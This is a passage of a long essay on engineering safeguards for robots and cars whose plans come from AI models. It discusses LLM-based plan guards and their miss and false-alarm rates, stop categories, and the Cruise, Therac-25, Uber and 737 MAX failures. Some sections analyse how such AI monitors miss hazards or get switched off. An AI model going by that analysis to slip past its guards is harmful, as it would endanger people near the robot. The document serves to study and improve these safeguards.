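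*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on language models. One writes the plan, a second reviews it for hazards, and a third scores the result against 15 risk criteria. Depending on the scene, the average was between 17 and 20 violations per task with GPT-4o and between 6 and 13 with DeepSeek-R1. If all three models overlook a danger, it doesn't appear in these results. Control barrier functions limit the robots' movements at a lower level, but they can't stop a robot from giving someone another person's pills.

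A guard with different training might make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, PlanGuard, to judge whether complete plans are safe. On 1,992 plans, about half of them unsafe, it was right 87% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right about 80% of the time, and two general content filters were right 57% and 59% of the time, not much better than guessing. The content filters look for harmful text, but a plan can be unsafe without containing any, such as a plan to put napkins beside a stove.

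Chen and colleagues also wrote 100 plans in which each step looks safe by itself, but half of the plans are dangerous as a whole. PlanGuard's scores imply that it caught 30 of the 50 dangerous plans when it judged each step separately and 44 when it judged the whole plan. But it also rejected 27 of the 50 safe plans when it judged them as a whole. Guards that judge single steps also raise false alarms. The larger version of the guard in *EMBGuard* (2026) recognised only 61.5% of safe cases as safe, compared with 42.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. PlanGuard is also not entirely separate from other AI models, because three of them labelled its training data. Experts checked 1% of these labels and agreed with 96% of those they checked.

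SafeGate's fixed rules remove one source of error, since they always reach the same decision from the same list of hazards. But a language model writes that list. If the model leaves out the chlorine gas, no rule applies and SafeGate authorises the command by default. Unlike a reactor's protection system, SafeGate therefore does not fail into a safe state when the model misses a hazard.

Engineers would probably struggle to give such a guard an integrity rating. On the main test, PlanGuard missed about one unsafe plan in eight, a risk reduction factor of about 8. Engineers may credit even an unrated control system in a process plant with a factor of almost 10. RoboGuard's reduction from 92.3% to 2.3% is a factor of 40, which falls in the range for SIL 1. But if it lets through 39% of unsafe commands, the factor is only about 2.6. A designer cannot justify using the higher figure without knowing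 which hazards the home will present. A rating also requires evidence about systematic failures, which include a language model's misinterpretation of a rule. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their approach could in principle meet the functional safety standard, but they left that outside the scope of their work. The human expert who checked each formula was probably the part of their design that came closest to meeting the standard.

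The miss rate matters more for a home robot than for equipment that rarely has to act. If the planner produces one dangerous plan a week, the number that the guard lets through in a year is:

52 × 0.023 ≈ 1 at RoboGuard's lower miss rate

52 × 0.12 ≈ 6 at PlanGuard's miss rate

52 × 0.39 ≈ 20 at RoboGuard's higher miss rate

Most of these plans might injure nobody, but as with the camera that overlooks one person in 1,000, maintenance cannot reduce the number.

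### Making the problem smaller

Defenders of separation can reasonably reply that the safeguard doesn't have to recognize every hazard if the robot can't create most of them. Designers can restrict the robot to a short list of tasks, keep dangerous tools and substances out of its reach, and rely on the protection built into appliances.

Appliance protection works best for hazards that can be measured before anyone is hurt. A pan that boils dry gets hotter, so a temperature sensor or a timer on the hob can switch off the heat, whatever the pan contains. This could prevent a fair number of accidents. In the tests by Farag and colleagues, when Gemini 3 Pro reviewed its own plans, 62% of its unsafe tasks were unsafe because of how it left things, such as an appliance running or a cupboard open. A timer can turn off the appliance, but it can't close the cupboard, and it would act too late for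 a metal spoon in a microwave, which can spark within seconds.

For other hazards, removing the robot's means of causing harm is more reliable. If the robot has a sealed tank with a single cleaning product and cannot open other bottles, it cannot mix two products. If the cellar door always opens from the inside with an ordinary handle, nobody can be trapped there, even if the planner can command an electronic lock directly, as the planner in *PAIR* can command household devices. These measures meet all three conditions for a clean separation, as long as no planner update gives the robot a way around them.

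Pills are harder to safeguard, because even if a locked dispenser released one person's dose at the right time, the robot might still take it to somebody else. A designer could stop the robot from handling medicine, but that would disappoint many of the people who most want a robot at home. Even then, a guest may leave tablets on the table. The robot has to recognise medicine to clear the table without touching any, so its safeguard needs AI again.

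A short list of tasks also has to limit how the robot can combine them. Suppose a planner picks from a fixed library of 20 skills in a house with 100 objects. A team of engineers could review all 2,000 pairs of skill and object. But a five-step plan can combine these pairs in 2,000<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, ways. Most are pointless or harmless, but turning on a burner and putting down napkins would each pass a review of single pairs, and a plan that does one after the other could start a fire. A fixed library like the one in *Pixel* stops the planner from inventing instructions but not from putting approved ones in a dangerous order.

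The list therefore helps most when the tasks are largely unrelated and involve few dangerous objects. A robot that only vacuums and carries laundry has no access to the hob, the microwave or the medicine cabinet, so its developers can improve its planner without reassessing the risks from those objects. They will have to reassess all of those risks if they later want the robot to cook.

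## What if stopping is not safe?

Most of the safeguards described so far cut the power or stop the machine. A thermal cut-out opens a circuit, and a runtime monitor applies the brakes. This works only if the machine is safe once stopped. An oven is, but a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright, and a car that stops in a traffic lane blocks the vehicles behind it.

### Three ways to stop a motor

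IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) matches each category to a safety function built into motor drives.

| Stop category | What happens to the motor | Drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once and coasts to a halt | Safe torque off |
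| 1 | It brakes under power, then loses power | Safe stop 1 |
| 2 | It brakes under power, then holds its position under power | Safe stop 2 |

Safe torque off is the simplest safety function. A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off in a pattern that produces a rotating magnetic field. Safe torque off uses a circuit to block the switching pulses, so the motor cannot produce torque, whatever the planner commands.

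A category 1 stop can halt a heavy machine sooner because the motor does the braking, but the drive has to keep working until the machine stops. In one version, a timer cuts the power after a fixed delay, and nothing checks the braking in the meantime. Werner and colleagues warn that a faulty drive could accelerate the motor during that delay. Another version monitors the deceleration and cuts the power if the motor is not slowing as it should. Werner and colleagues consider this monitoring essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and could break loose.

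An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off, which is hazardous for a machine that needs power to be safe. An arm held up by a motor, for example, will drop unless it has a mechanical brake. A drive also usually cuts the torque when it detects a fault in itself. In every drive that Werner and colleagues knew of, the power unit had only one channel, so a single fault could weaken or end the braking. They explain that designers normally assume a machine without power is safe, and therefore do not require the motor control to stay available.

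### Falling, spilling and letting go

A standing humanoid constantly adjusts its joints to keep its balance, so it falls if safe torque off acts on its legs. For a rough estimate, we can treat the robot as a rigid, uniform pole of height L that tips over about its feet. Its head hits the floor at a speed of:

v = √(3 × g × L)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A robot 1.7 m tall would hit the floor at 7.1 m/s, or about 25 km/h, roughly 1.2 s after starting from a lean of 5°. If it weighed 60 kg, the fall would release about 500 J. A real humanoid's knees would buckle, so it would probably land more slowly, but it could still hit anyone within about 1.7 m. Joint brakes would not prevent this, because they would freeze the robot in its current posture, which may be unbalanced if it is halfway through a step.

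A robot on a stable base can still spill hot soup. When it brakes at a rate a, the soup in a pan of width w rises at the front edge by:

rise = (w ÷ 2) × (a ÷ g)

The wheeled home robot in the earlier examples brakes at 2 m/s². In a pan 20 cm wide, this raises the soup by about 2 cm, and sloshing can double that. To keep the rise to 2 cm even with sloshing, the robot would have to brake at only 1 m/s². It would then need much more room to avoid someone walking towards it, as it would on a greasy floor. Some drives can limit acceleration and braking, and Werner and colleagues suggest this function for carrying open vessels of liquid. But a limit that prevents scalds makes collisions more likely, so the right value depends on what is in the pan and who is nearby.

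Grippers pose a similar problem. One that opens when it loses power will drop the pan. If springs keep it closed, it will hold on to the pan, but it would also hold on to a trapped wrist. And if a robot loses power while lifting a patient out of bed, it should neither drop the patient nor leave them hanging. Designers have to choose one response to a power cut in advance, although the safe response depends on what the robot is holding.

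### Where should a car stop?

Automated driving uses the term "minimal risk condition", which is more modest than "safe state". It means a stable, stopped condition that a car enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish its trip. The best place to stop depends on the traffic and on what the car can still do.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had a graded list of responses to faults. It published the list in an analysis it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering firm (Cruise, 2024).

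| Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|
| Harmless fault | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| Reduced driving performance | Pull over at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while a backup steers away from intersections and other high-risk areas |
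| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The responses become simpler as the car loses more of its abilities. Stopping in the lane requires little information about its surroundings, but other vehicles may hit the car there. To pull over, the car has to steer, find a suitable place and check that nobody is in the way.

The car also had to choose a response after a collision. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), it often pulled over but sometimes stayed where it was, depending on who or what was involved, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe the impact seemed.

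### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Exponent reconstructed what happened next, measuring time from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane |
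| −0.25 s | The car's software begins to command braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a halt |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

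Exponent found no evidence that broken hardware or a software fault had contributed. The collision detection system calculated the point of impact from the car's record of where nearby objects were. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for this could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the system placed her at the side of the car. It would have triggered an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but for a side collision it triggered a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on.

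The car's fallback depended on perception when perception was least reliable. The collision system did not need to classify the pedestrian correctly, because it was designed to treat everything other than a vehicle or large object as a person. But it still needed her position, and she was hard to track because the first collision had sent her tumbling across the road.

A cruder check stopped the car, but it acted only after the car had been moving for four seconds. The left rear wheel was not turning in step with the others, and the software took this as a sign of a malfunction. The check didn't require the car to know that anybody was underneath. A side camera had shown her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

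Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) cites the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

Cruise could have used a much simpler rule: after any collision, stay put until a person has checked. This would have prevented the dragging without any perception beyond detecting the impact, but the car would also have blocked a lane after every minor bump. Suppose p is the probability that somebody is under the car, and D is the harm from dragging them. Let q be the probability that another vehicle hits the car if it stays, and R the resulting harm. Pulling over is better only if:

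p × D < q × R

Both probabilities depend on the scene, so a car that has to estimate them needs perception again. Designers could instead settle the question in advance for each type of road, for example by making cars stay where they stop on city streets and pull over only on motorways. They could also make the car pause before pulling over. The Cruise car was stationary for less than 0.1 s, which was too short for a remote operator to look at the camera images.

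### A standard for robots that can fall over

Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots in industry. According to a proposal listed by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap.

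The ISO draft covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have legs or wheels, and any number of arms. In a ZDNet Korea report (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, explains that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is. The committee therefore grouped robots by whether they can fall when they lose power, because existing safety measures can simply turn off the ones that stay upright.

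The project won approval in May 2025 and has a 36-month schedule, which puts publication at about May 2028. By June 2026 ISO had opened consultation on a committee draft, an early stage at which national members comment on the text. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a trade magazine's guide, still listed the standard as unpublished, with no announced date. China had already made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to an official cited in Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots* (2026).

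The draft standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not apply to a humanoid in a home kitchen even after ISO publishes it. It also leaves out hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal and acid, so a factory that wanted a humanoid to carry them would need other guidance.

### When the fallback has to decide

A humanoid can avoid a fall by making a category 1 stop, in which it steps into a stable stance, kneels or sits down, and then cuts the power. But its balance controller has to keep working throughout, so it becomes part of the safety function and needs an integrity rating. The humanoid described earlier had this problem, because its certified stop message ended at an unrated computer. If the robot needs two seconds to kneel, a timer that cuts the power has to wait that long, and a faulty motor could do damage in the meantime.

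The fallback for a humanoid is therefore much more complicated than a relay, although it may still be simpler than the planner. To kneel, the robot needs to know its joint angles, its tilt and the forces on its feet, which sensors can measure directly. Engineers can test the fallback controller on these quantities without considering how the planner interprets requests.

But a fallback that has to decide whether to open a gripper or drive away from a collision needs to recognise people, and it may then make the same mistakes as the planner. Each special-case response that engineers add is another decision to verify and another way for the safeguard to choose wrongly. The safeguard was supposed to make the planner's errors harmless by being simple and independent, but these additions make it more like a second planner.

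### Building machines that can stop safely

Designers can avoid much of this complexity by making the machine safe without power. A wheeled base with heavy batteries near the floor stays upright when its motors stop. If its centre of mass is at height h and a horizontal distance b behind the front wheels, it begins to tip forward when it brakes harder than:

a = g × b ÷ h

For a 40 kg robot with b at 0.25 m and h at 0.6 m, the limit is 4.1 m/s². If the robot holds 5 kg of shopping 0.5 m in front of the wheels and 1 m above the floor, the limit drops to 2.5 m/s². The robot's stability therefore depends on a maximum load and reach, which simple sensors can enforce without identifying the shopping.

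Low mass makes a fall less dangerous, but it does not make the fall slower. Halving the mass of the 60 kg humanoid would halve the energy of its fall to 250 J, but its head would still hit the floor at 7.1 m/s. Making it half as tall with the same proportions would reduce its mass to 7.5 kg and the energy to about 31 J, but it could no longer reach most kitchen counters. Soft or flexible parts can help too. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and finds recent research on mechanisms that yield on contact and on control that handles hardware failures and falls.

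Spring-operated brakes are a good solution for an arm on a stable base, because the springs apply them when the power fails. Werner and colleagues recommend testing such a brake regularly by having the motor push against it with 1.3 times the maximum load torque. A home robot could run this test itself before it starts work. Werner and colleagues also recommend measuring the machine's braking distance at least once a year, which a household would be less likely to arrange.

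Cutting power to a legged robot could connect its leg motors to resistors, without any software. The motors would then act as generators and slow the folding of the knees. This would soften a collapse straight down but would not stop the robot from toppling sideways, so a humanoid would still need active control to reach the floor safely.

Limits on what the robot may carry remove some of the hardest choices. If the soup is in a sealed container, the robot can brake hard for a person without scalding anyone. A gripper weak enough for a person to pull free can safely stay closed when the power fails, although it may be too weak to hold a full saucepan. If the robot never lifts people, its designers don't have to decide whether it should let go of someone when it stops. Cutting the power to a light, wheeled robot with these limits is usually safe, unless it stops in the only doorway and blocks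 the way out.

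## What has undone the separation in real systems?

A light, wheeled robot may be safe once its power is off, but something still has to cut the power at the right moment. In the four cases below, engineers already knew how to build the protection. One manufacturer replaced it with software, a developer switched it off, another manufacturer underestimated the danger, and intruders got into a plant's safety controllers. None of the machines ran on a language model, but people could weaken a robot's protection in the same ways.

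### Interlocks replaced by software

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave patients six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays, which required about 100 times as much beam current and a filter that absorbed much of the beam's energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the high-current beam without the filter.

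Two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, were adapted from machines that had worked without a computer, and they kept the hardware interlocks. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software both to position the turntable and to check its position. A software error could therefore create the danger and conceal it, so the design failed the independence condition. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup> but gave no reason for the figure.

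The Therac-20's software contained the same error that caused two Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks prevented any injuries. The interlocks also hid the error, which nobody recognised in the Therac-20 until after the Therac-25 accidents. Good safeguards on a home robot could hide faults in its planner in the same way. If nobody records how often the safeguards intervene, the planner will look safer than it is, and removing a safeguard may seem harmless.

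After the second overdose, a consultant recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position. AECL modified the existing switches instead and claimed that this reduced the hazard rate by at least five orders of magnitude, although it had not been able to reproduce the fault. Four of the six overdoses happened after that. AECL's 1987 corrective plan added the independent device, along with a circuit that measures the radiation directly and stops the beam after one pulse if the level is too high. Leveson and Turner say this circuit protects against a wide range of hardware and software faults.

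### Emergency braking switched off

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. Volvo's automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives two technical reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems commanded braking.

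Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, even the software's maximum braking could not prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to soften an impact.

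At the start of the delay the car was about 22 m from the woman and travelling at 19.3 m/s. If it had braked immediately at the software's limit of 7 m/s², its speed at impact would have been:

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s

That is 28 km/h, compared with the actual 63 km/h. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have slowed much less.

Uber relied on a human operator to handle such emergencies. Until the previous autumn, it had put two people in each car. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked back at the road about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

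Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on and with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. The technical obstacles to leaving the braking on were evidently solvable. When Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes, and it now left Volvo's emergency braking on.

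### A hazard rated too low

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wings appeared to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. False readings of this angle triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that investigators found a badly calibrated replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the aircraft's trim as separate safety issues.

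Aircraft designers classify each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the class determines how rare the failure must be. Boeing had classified an MCAS malfunction as "major". Under the usual guidance, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion and must not result from any single fault. Classifying a catastrophic failure as major could therefore make the allowed failure rate 10,000 times higher and permit a design that relies on one sensor.

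The classification depended on an assumption about pilots. Indonesian investigators, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, found that Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and MCAS kept activating. When the NTSB issued recommendations on such assumptions, its chairman said that neither crew had reacted as Boeing and the FAA had expected. The table of contents in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* lists Boeing's rejection of an MCAS indicator light, which could have shown the pilots what was moving the nose.

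The false sensor reading also set off other warnings. On the Ethiopian flight, a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall started immediately after take-off and did not stop, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The pilots were the safeguard against MCAS, and the bad reading that triggered MCAS also made it harder for them to work out what was wrong.

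### Intruders in the safety system

In 2017, malware known as Triton reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian research institute. A US indictment accuses an employee of the institute and his co-conspirators of causing two emergency shutdowns at the plant, according to SecurityWeek. The US Justice Department alleges that the intruders meant to disable the safety systems, which could have led to injuries and damage. TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks* reports that the attack instead failed when the emergency shutdown controls were triggered.

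The plant's safety equipment went into its safe state, but a plant owner cannot count on the same outcome next time. The usual accident calculation assumes that a safety function fails independently of the demands on it. But an intruder could disable the safety function and then create the demand, which would make the probability of failure 1, however reliable the hardware is.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, covers cybersecurity where an intrusion could affect safety. A manufacturer has to consider who could reach the robot's safety settings, as well as how often its parts fail. This matters especially for a robot with an AI planner, since many planners use a network connection to receive updates and control other devices. A planner that can write software and send it over the same network as the safety controller is another possible source of unwanted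 changes. Engineers can prevent this by allowing changes to the safety program only when somebody is physically present at the machine, although this would also make mistakes in the program slower to fix.

### Failures with a shared cause

A common-cause failure happens when one event disables several parts that are supposed to back each other up. Shared power supplies, processors and sensors are typical causes. Uber's two driving systems shared a brake module and a radio band, and MCAS and several cockpit warnings depended on the same angle reading. The hypervisor that separated Nesti and colleagues' neural network from its monitor could not protect the network or the monitor from a fault in the chip they shared or in its power supply.

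The beta factor, β, is the share of a part's dangerous failures that also affect its backup. Suppose a robot has two identical scanners, and either can stop it. As in the earlier example of a relay or valve, each scanner has a λ × T of 0.002, where λ is its rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. The probability that both have failed when someone steps in front of the robot is roughly:

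(λ × T)² ÷ 3 + β × λ × T ÷ 2

The first term covers independent failures and the second covers shared ones. If β is zero, the result is about 1.3 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, or one in 750,000. If β is 5%, the second term adds 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, and the result is about one in 20,000. Shared causes then account for almost all of the risk, so a third identical scanner would hardly help. Failures that affect both scanners are too rare to count in a normal test, so engineers usually estimate β from a checklist of factors such as physical separation, different designs and staff training.

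The same problem can also make both the planner and its safeguard fail. Suppose the safeguard misses one in 1,000 of the planner's dangerous commands when the two fail independently. If 1% of the dangerous commands come from a problem that also disables the safeguard, such as an overheating computer that runs both, the safeguard misses about 11 in 1,000. Accidents become about 11 times as frequent, even though each part is as reliable as before.

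### Alarms that people stop believing

Uber's engineers suppressed braking because they expected false alarms. The Therac-25's operators had a similar problem, because most malfunctions did not affect patient safety. One clinic averaged 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After many of the machine's malfunctions, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key.

At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine paused after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as was standard practice, but the machine paused again, and the operator tried to give the treatment five times in all. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal single dose. At another clinic, an operator testified that her training had led her to believe that the many safety mechanisms made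 an overdose virtually impossible.

Owners of home robots are likely to learn the same habit. SafeGate, the checking system described earlier, held back about 7% of safe commands in its designers' test. Suppose an owner gives a robot 20 commands a day, and one command a week is dangerous. At the rate in the test, SafeGate would hold back about ten safe commands a week. Even if it caught every dangerous command, about ten of every eleven commands it held back would be safe. If there is an override button, the owner will probably be pressing it out of habit by the time a warning is justified.

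ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on machine guards, includes guidance for designers on considering why someone might want to defeat an interlock and reducing the incentive. A factory can also assign a supervisor to look for bypassed guards. At home, the person who finds the safeguard annoying is usually the person in charge of the robot. The robot's designers could remove the option to override the safeguard, but people may then stop using the robot or buy one with a less cautious safeguard. Reducing false alarms therefore helps make the safeguard effective.

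### Can a part be safe by itself?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that engineers cannot establish a machine's safety by checking its parts separately. Leveson and Turner wrote, "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". The Therac-20 and Therac-25 had some of the same software. That software injured nobody in the Therac-20 but killed people in the Therac-25, so examining it alone could not have shown whether it was safe.

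Leveson also argues that an accident can happen when every part works as specified. She and Turner regard the coding errors in the Therac-25 as unusual, because most computer-related accidents come from omissions in the requirements. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the spacecraft's legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software interpreted this as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors behaved as expected, and the software met its requirements, which did not include ignoring the signal.

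The Tempe crash is similar. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Its software suppressed braking and Volvo's emergency braking stayed off, both as designed. The distracted operator broke the company's rules, but the NTSB describes such distraction as a typical effect of relying on automation.

To find problems of this kind, Leveson developed a hazard analysis method that starts from commands instead of broken parts. For each command, analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, leave it out, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long. For "turn on the hob", these questions quickly lead to the pan that boils dry and the burner with napkins beside it, although an analyst still has to think of the possibility that napkins are there.

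Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the legal scholar William Widen make a related argument about automated vehicles in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They write that current standards focus on reducing risks from identified hazards and assume that a human supervises the vehicle. Human drivers deal with many situations that no engineer wrote down. For instance, they may decide that the fog is too thick to drive in, or get out to look after feeling a bump. Without a driver, the vehicle has to detect when it has reached its limits and deal with an open-ended environment. It also has to comply with legal and ethical constraints, so a low average accident rate is not enough. A car could therefore meet the required integrity rating for every listed hazard and still be unsafe, as the Cruise car was when it drove on with a pedestrian underneath.

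These arguments count mainly against the claims that a separate safeguard is enough and that the AI software can be updated freely. If a safeguard is adequate only with a particular planner, a particular kitchen and an attentive owner, its certificate is weak evidence of safety once one of these changes. Leveson and Turner still advise engineers to keep separate hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and never to let a single software error cause a catastrophe. But in *The Therac-25*, an article written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, which would undermine the independence that makes them valuable.

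### Were these failures of separation?

A functional-safety engineer could reply that none of these cases shows a properly specified, independent safeguard failing. In this view, the companies abandoned the separation or specified it badly, so the remedy is to specify it well and keep it in place.

The reply is most convincing for the Therac-25. The Therac-20 had the same software error, but its hardware interlocks were intact and it injured nobody. A beam cut-off based on measured radiation would have met all three conditions for this hazard, since it works the same way whatever the software does. But AECL could remove the interlocks only because it was free to decide that software made them unnecessary. Leveson and Turner wrote in 1993 that more companies were deciding hardware interlocks were not worth the expense. A manufacturer under pressure to make a cheaper home robot could easily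 decide the same after a few years without accidents, so keeping the separation also requires someone with the authority to stop the manufacturer from removing it.

The reply also holds fairly well for the Uber crash. The car already had a second system, which would have prevented the collision in most of Volvo's simulations. But Volvo had designed it to assist a human driver, not to protect people from an automated driver added later. It worked only up to certain speeds and relied on a camera and radar to recognise pedestrians, so it would not have met the condition of sufficiency. It also could not run alongside Uber's system until engineers redesigned the radars and the brake priorities. A developer who adds an AI planner to an existing machine may face similar conflicts, and the easiest way to resolve them is to switch off the old protection.

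Leveson's argument is stronger for the 737 MAX, because a functional safety rating for any part depends on a correct account of the whole system. A stricter classification would probably have required MCAS to compare both sensors, as Boeing's redesign now does. The pilots also had switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor, whatever MCAS commanded, and the crew of the previous flight on the Lion Air aircraft had used them and landed safely. But the switches helped only if the pilots realised in time that they needed them, and the low classification depended on how quickly they would do so. To rate MCAS correctly, Boeing needed to know how tired, startled or badly informed pilots would respond to several alarms at once, which it could not learn by examining MCAS alone.

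This applies to a home robot whose designers rely on the owner to press an emergency stop. If they assume the owner will press it within three seconds, a risk assessment might justify a weaker automatic safeguard. But the owner may be asleep, in another room, unable to reach the button or unaware that anything is wrong. This also applies to a robot that asks its owner to approve uncertain plans, since people who approve hundreds of harmless plans will eventually approve a dangerous one without reading it.

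Triton is evidence for both sides. The attack reportedly ended in an emergency shutdown, which is what safety engineers want from a system that is no longer reliable. But a safety controller that intruders can reach is not fully independent, even if it has its own sensors, processor and power supply. A thermal cut-out with no network connection avoids this problem, but a safeguard that needs frequent software updates to recognise new objects and hazards must remain accessible, and protecting that access becomes part of the safety case.

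## What do the safety standards let AI do, and what happens after an update?

An assessor who certifies a home robot's emergency stop checks a specific design for a specific use. A neural network is hard to check this way, and monthly changes to the planner may soon change what the robot is used for.

### Why learned software fits badly

IEC 61508 sets numerical limits on how often hardware may fail at random. Software errors have no such failure rate, so the standard prescribes how software is developed. Engineers write requirements, trace each one through the design and code, and then review and test the result, using stricter methods at higher integrity levels.

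Little of this transfers to a network trained to recognise people. Nobody can write a complete requirement for what a person looks like from every angle, so developers supply examples instead. Reviewers can read the code, but what the network has learned is in millions of weights they can't interpret. Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests have run. But a network performs much the same multiplications on every image, so one photograph can run nearly all its code and reveal almost nothing about how it will handle the next.

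*AI at work* (2021) describes ISO 13849, the standard that defines performance levels, as derived from IEC 61508. ISO 13849 has a similar gap. A machine builder calculates the performance level from the layout of the circuit, the life of its parts, the share of faults it detects and its protection against failures with a common cause. A camera could do very well on all four and still fail to detect a crouching child, because nothing in the camera has broken.

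Engineers found little help with AI in the standards. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Two German occupational safety experts, writing in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, found no usable guidance on AI in that edition. For cars, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggested separate requirements for functions that engineers cannot fully specify, such as recognising a pedestrian.

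### Usage levels and technology classes

In 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, to help engineers with this problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. The report gives an example classification scheme but sets no requirements that a product could be certified against. The scheme's usage levels describe how an AI component could affect a safety function. The home-robot examples below are one interpretation, since TR 5469 does not discuss such a robot.

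| Level | Role of the AI | Example in the home robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make decisions automatically | A network that recognises people and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make such decisions | A network that reports a dirty lidar lens |
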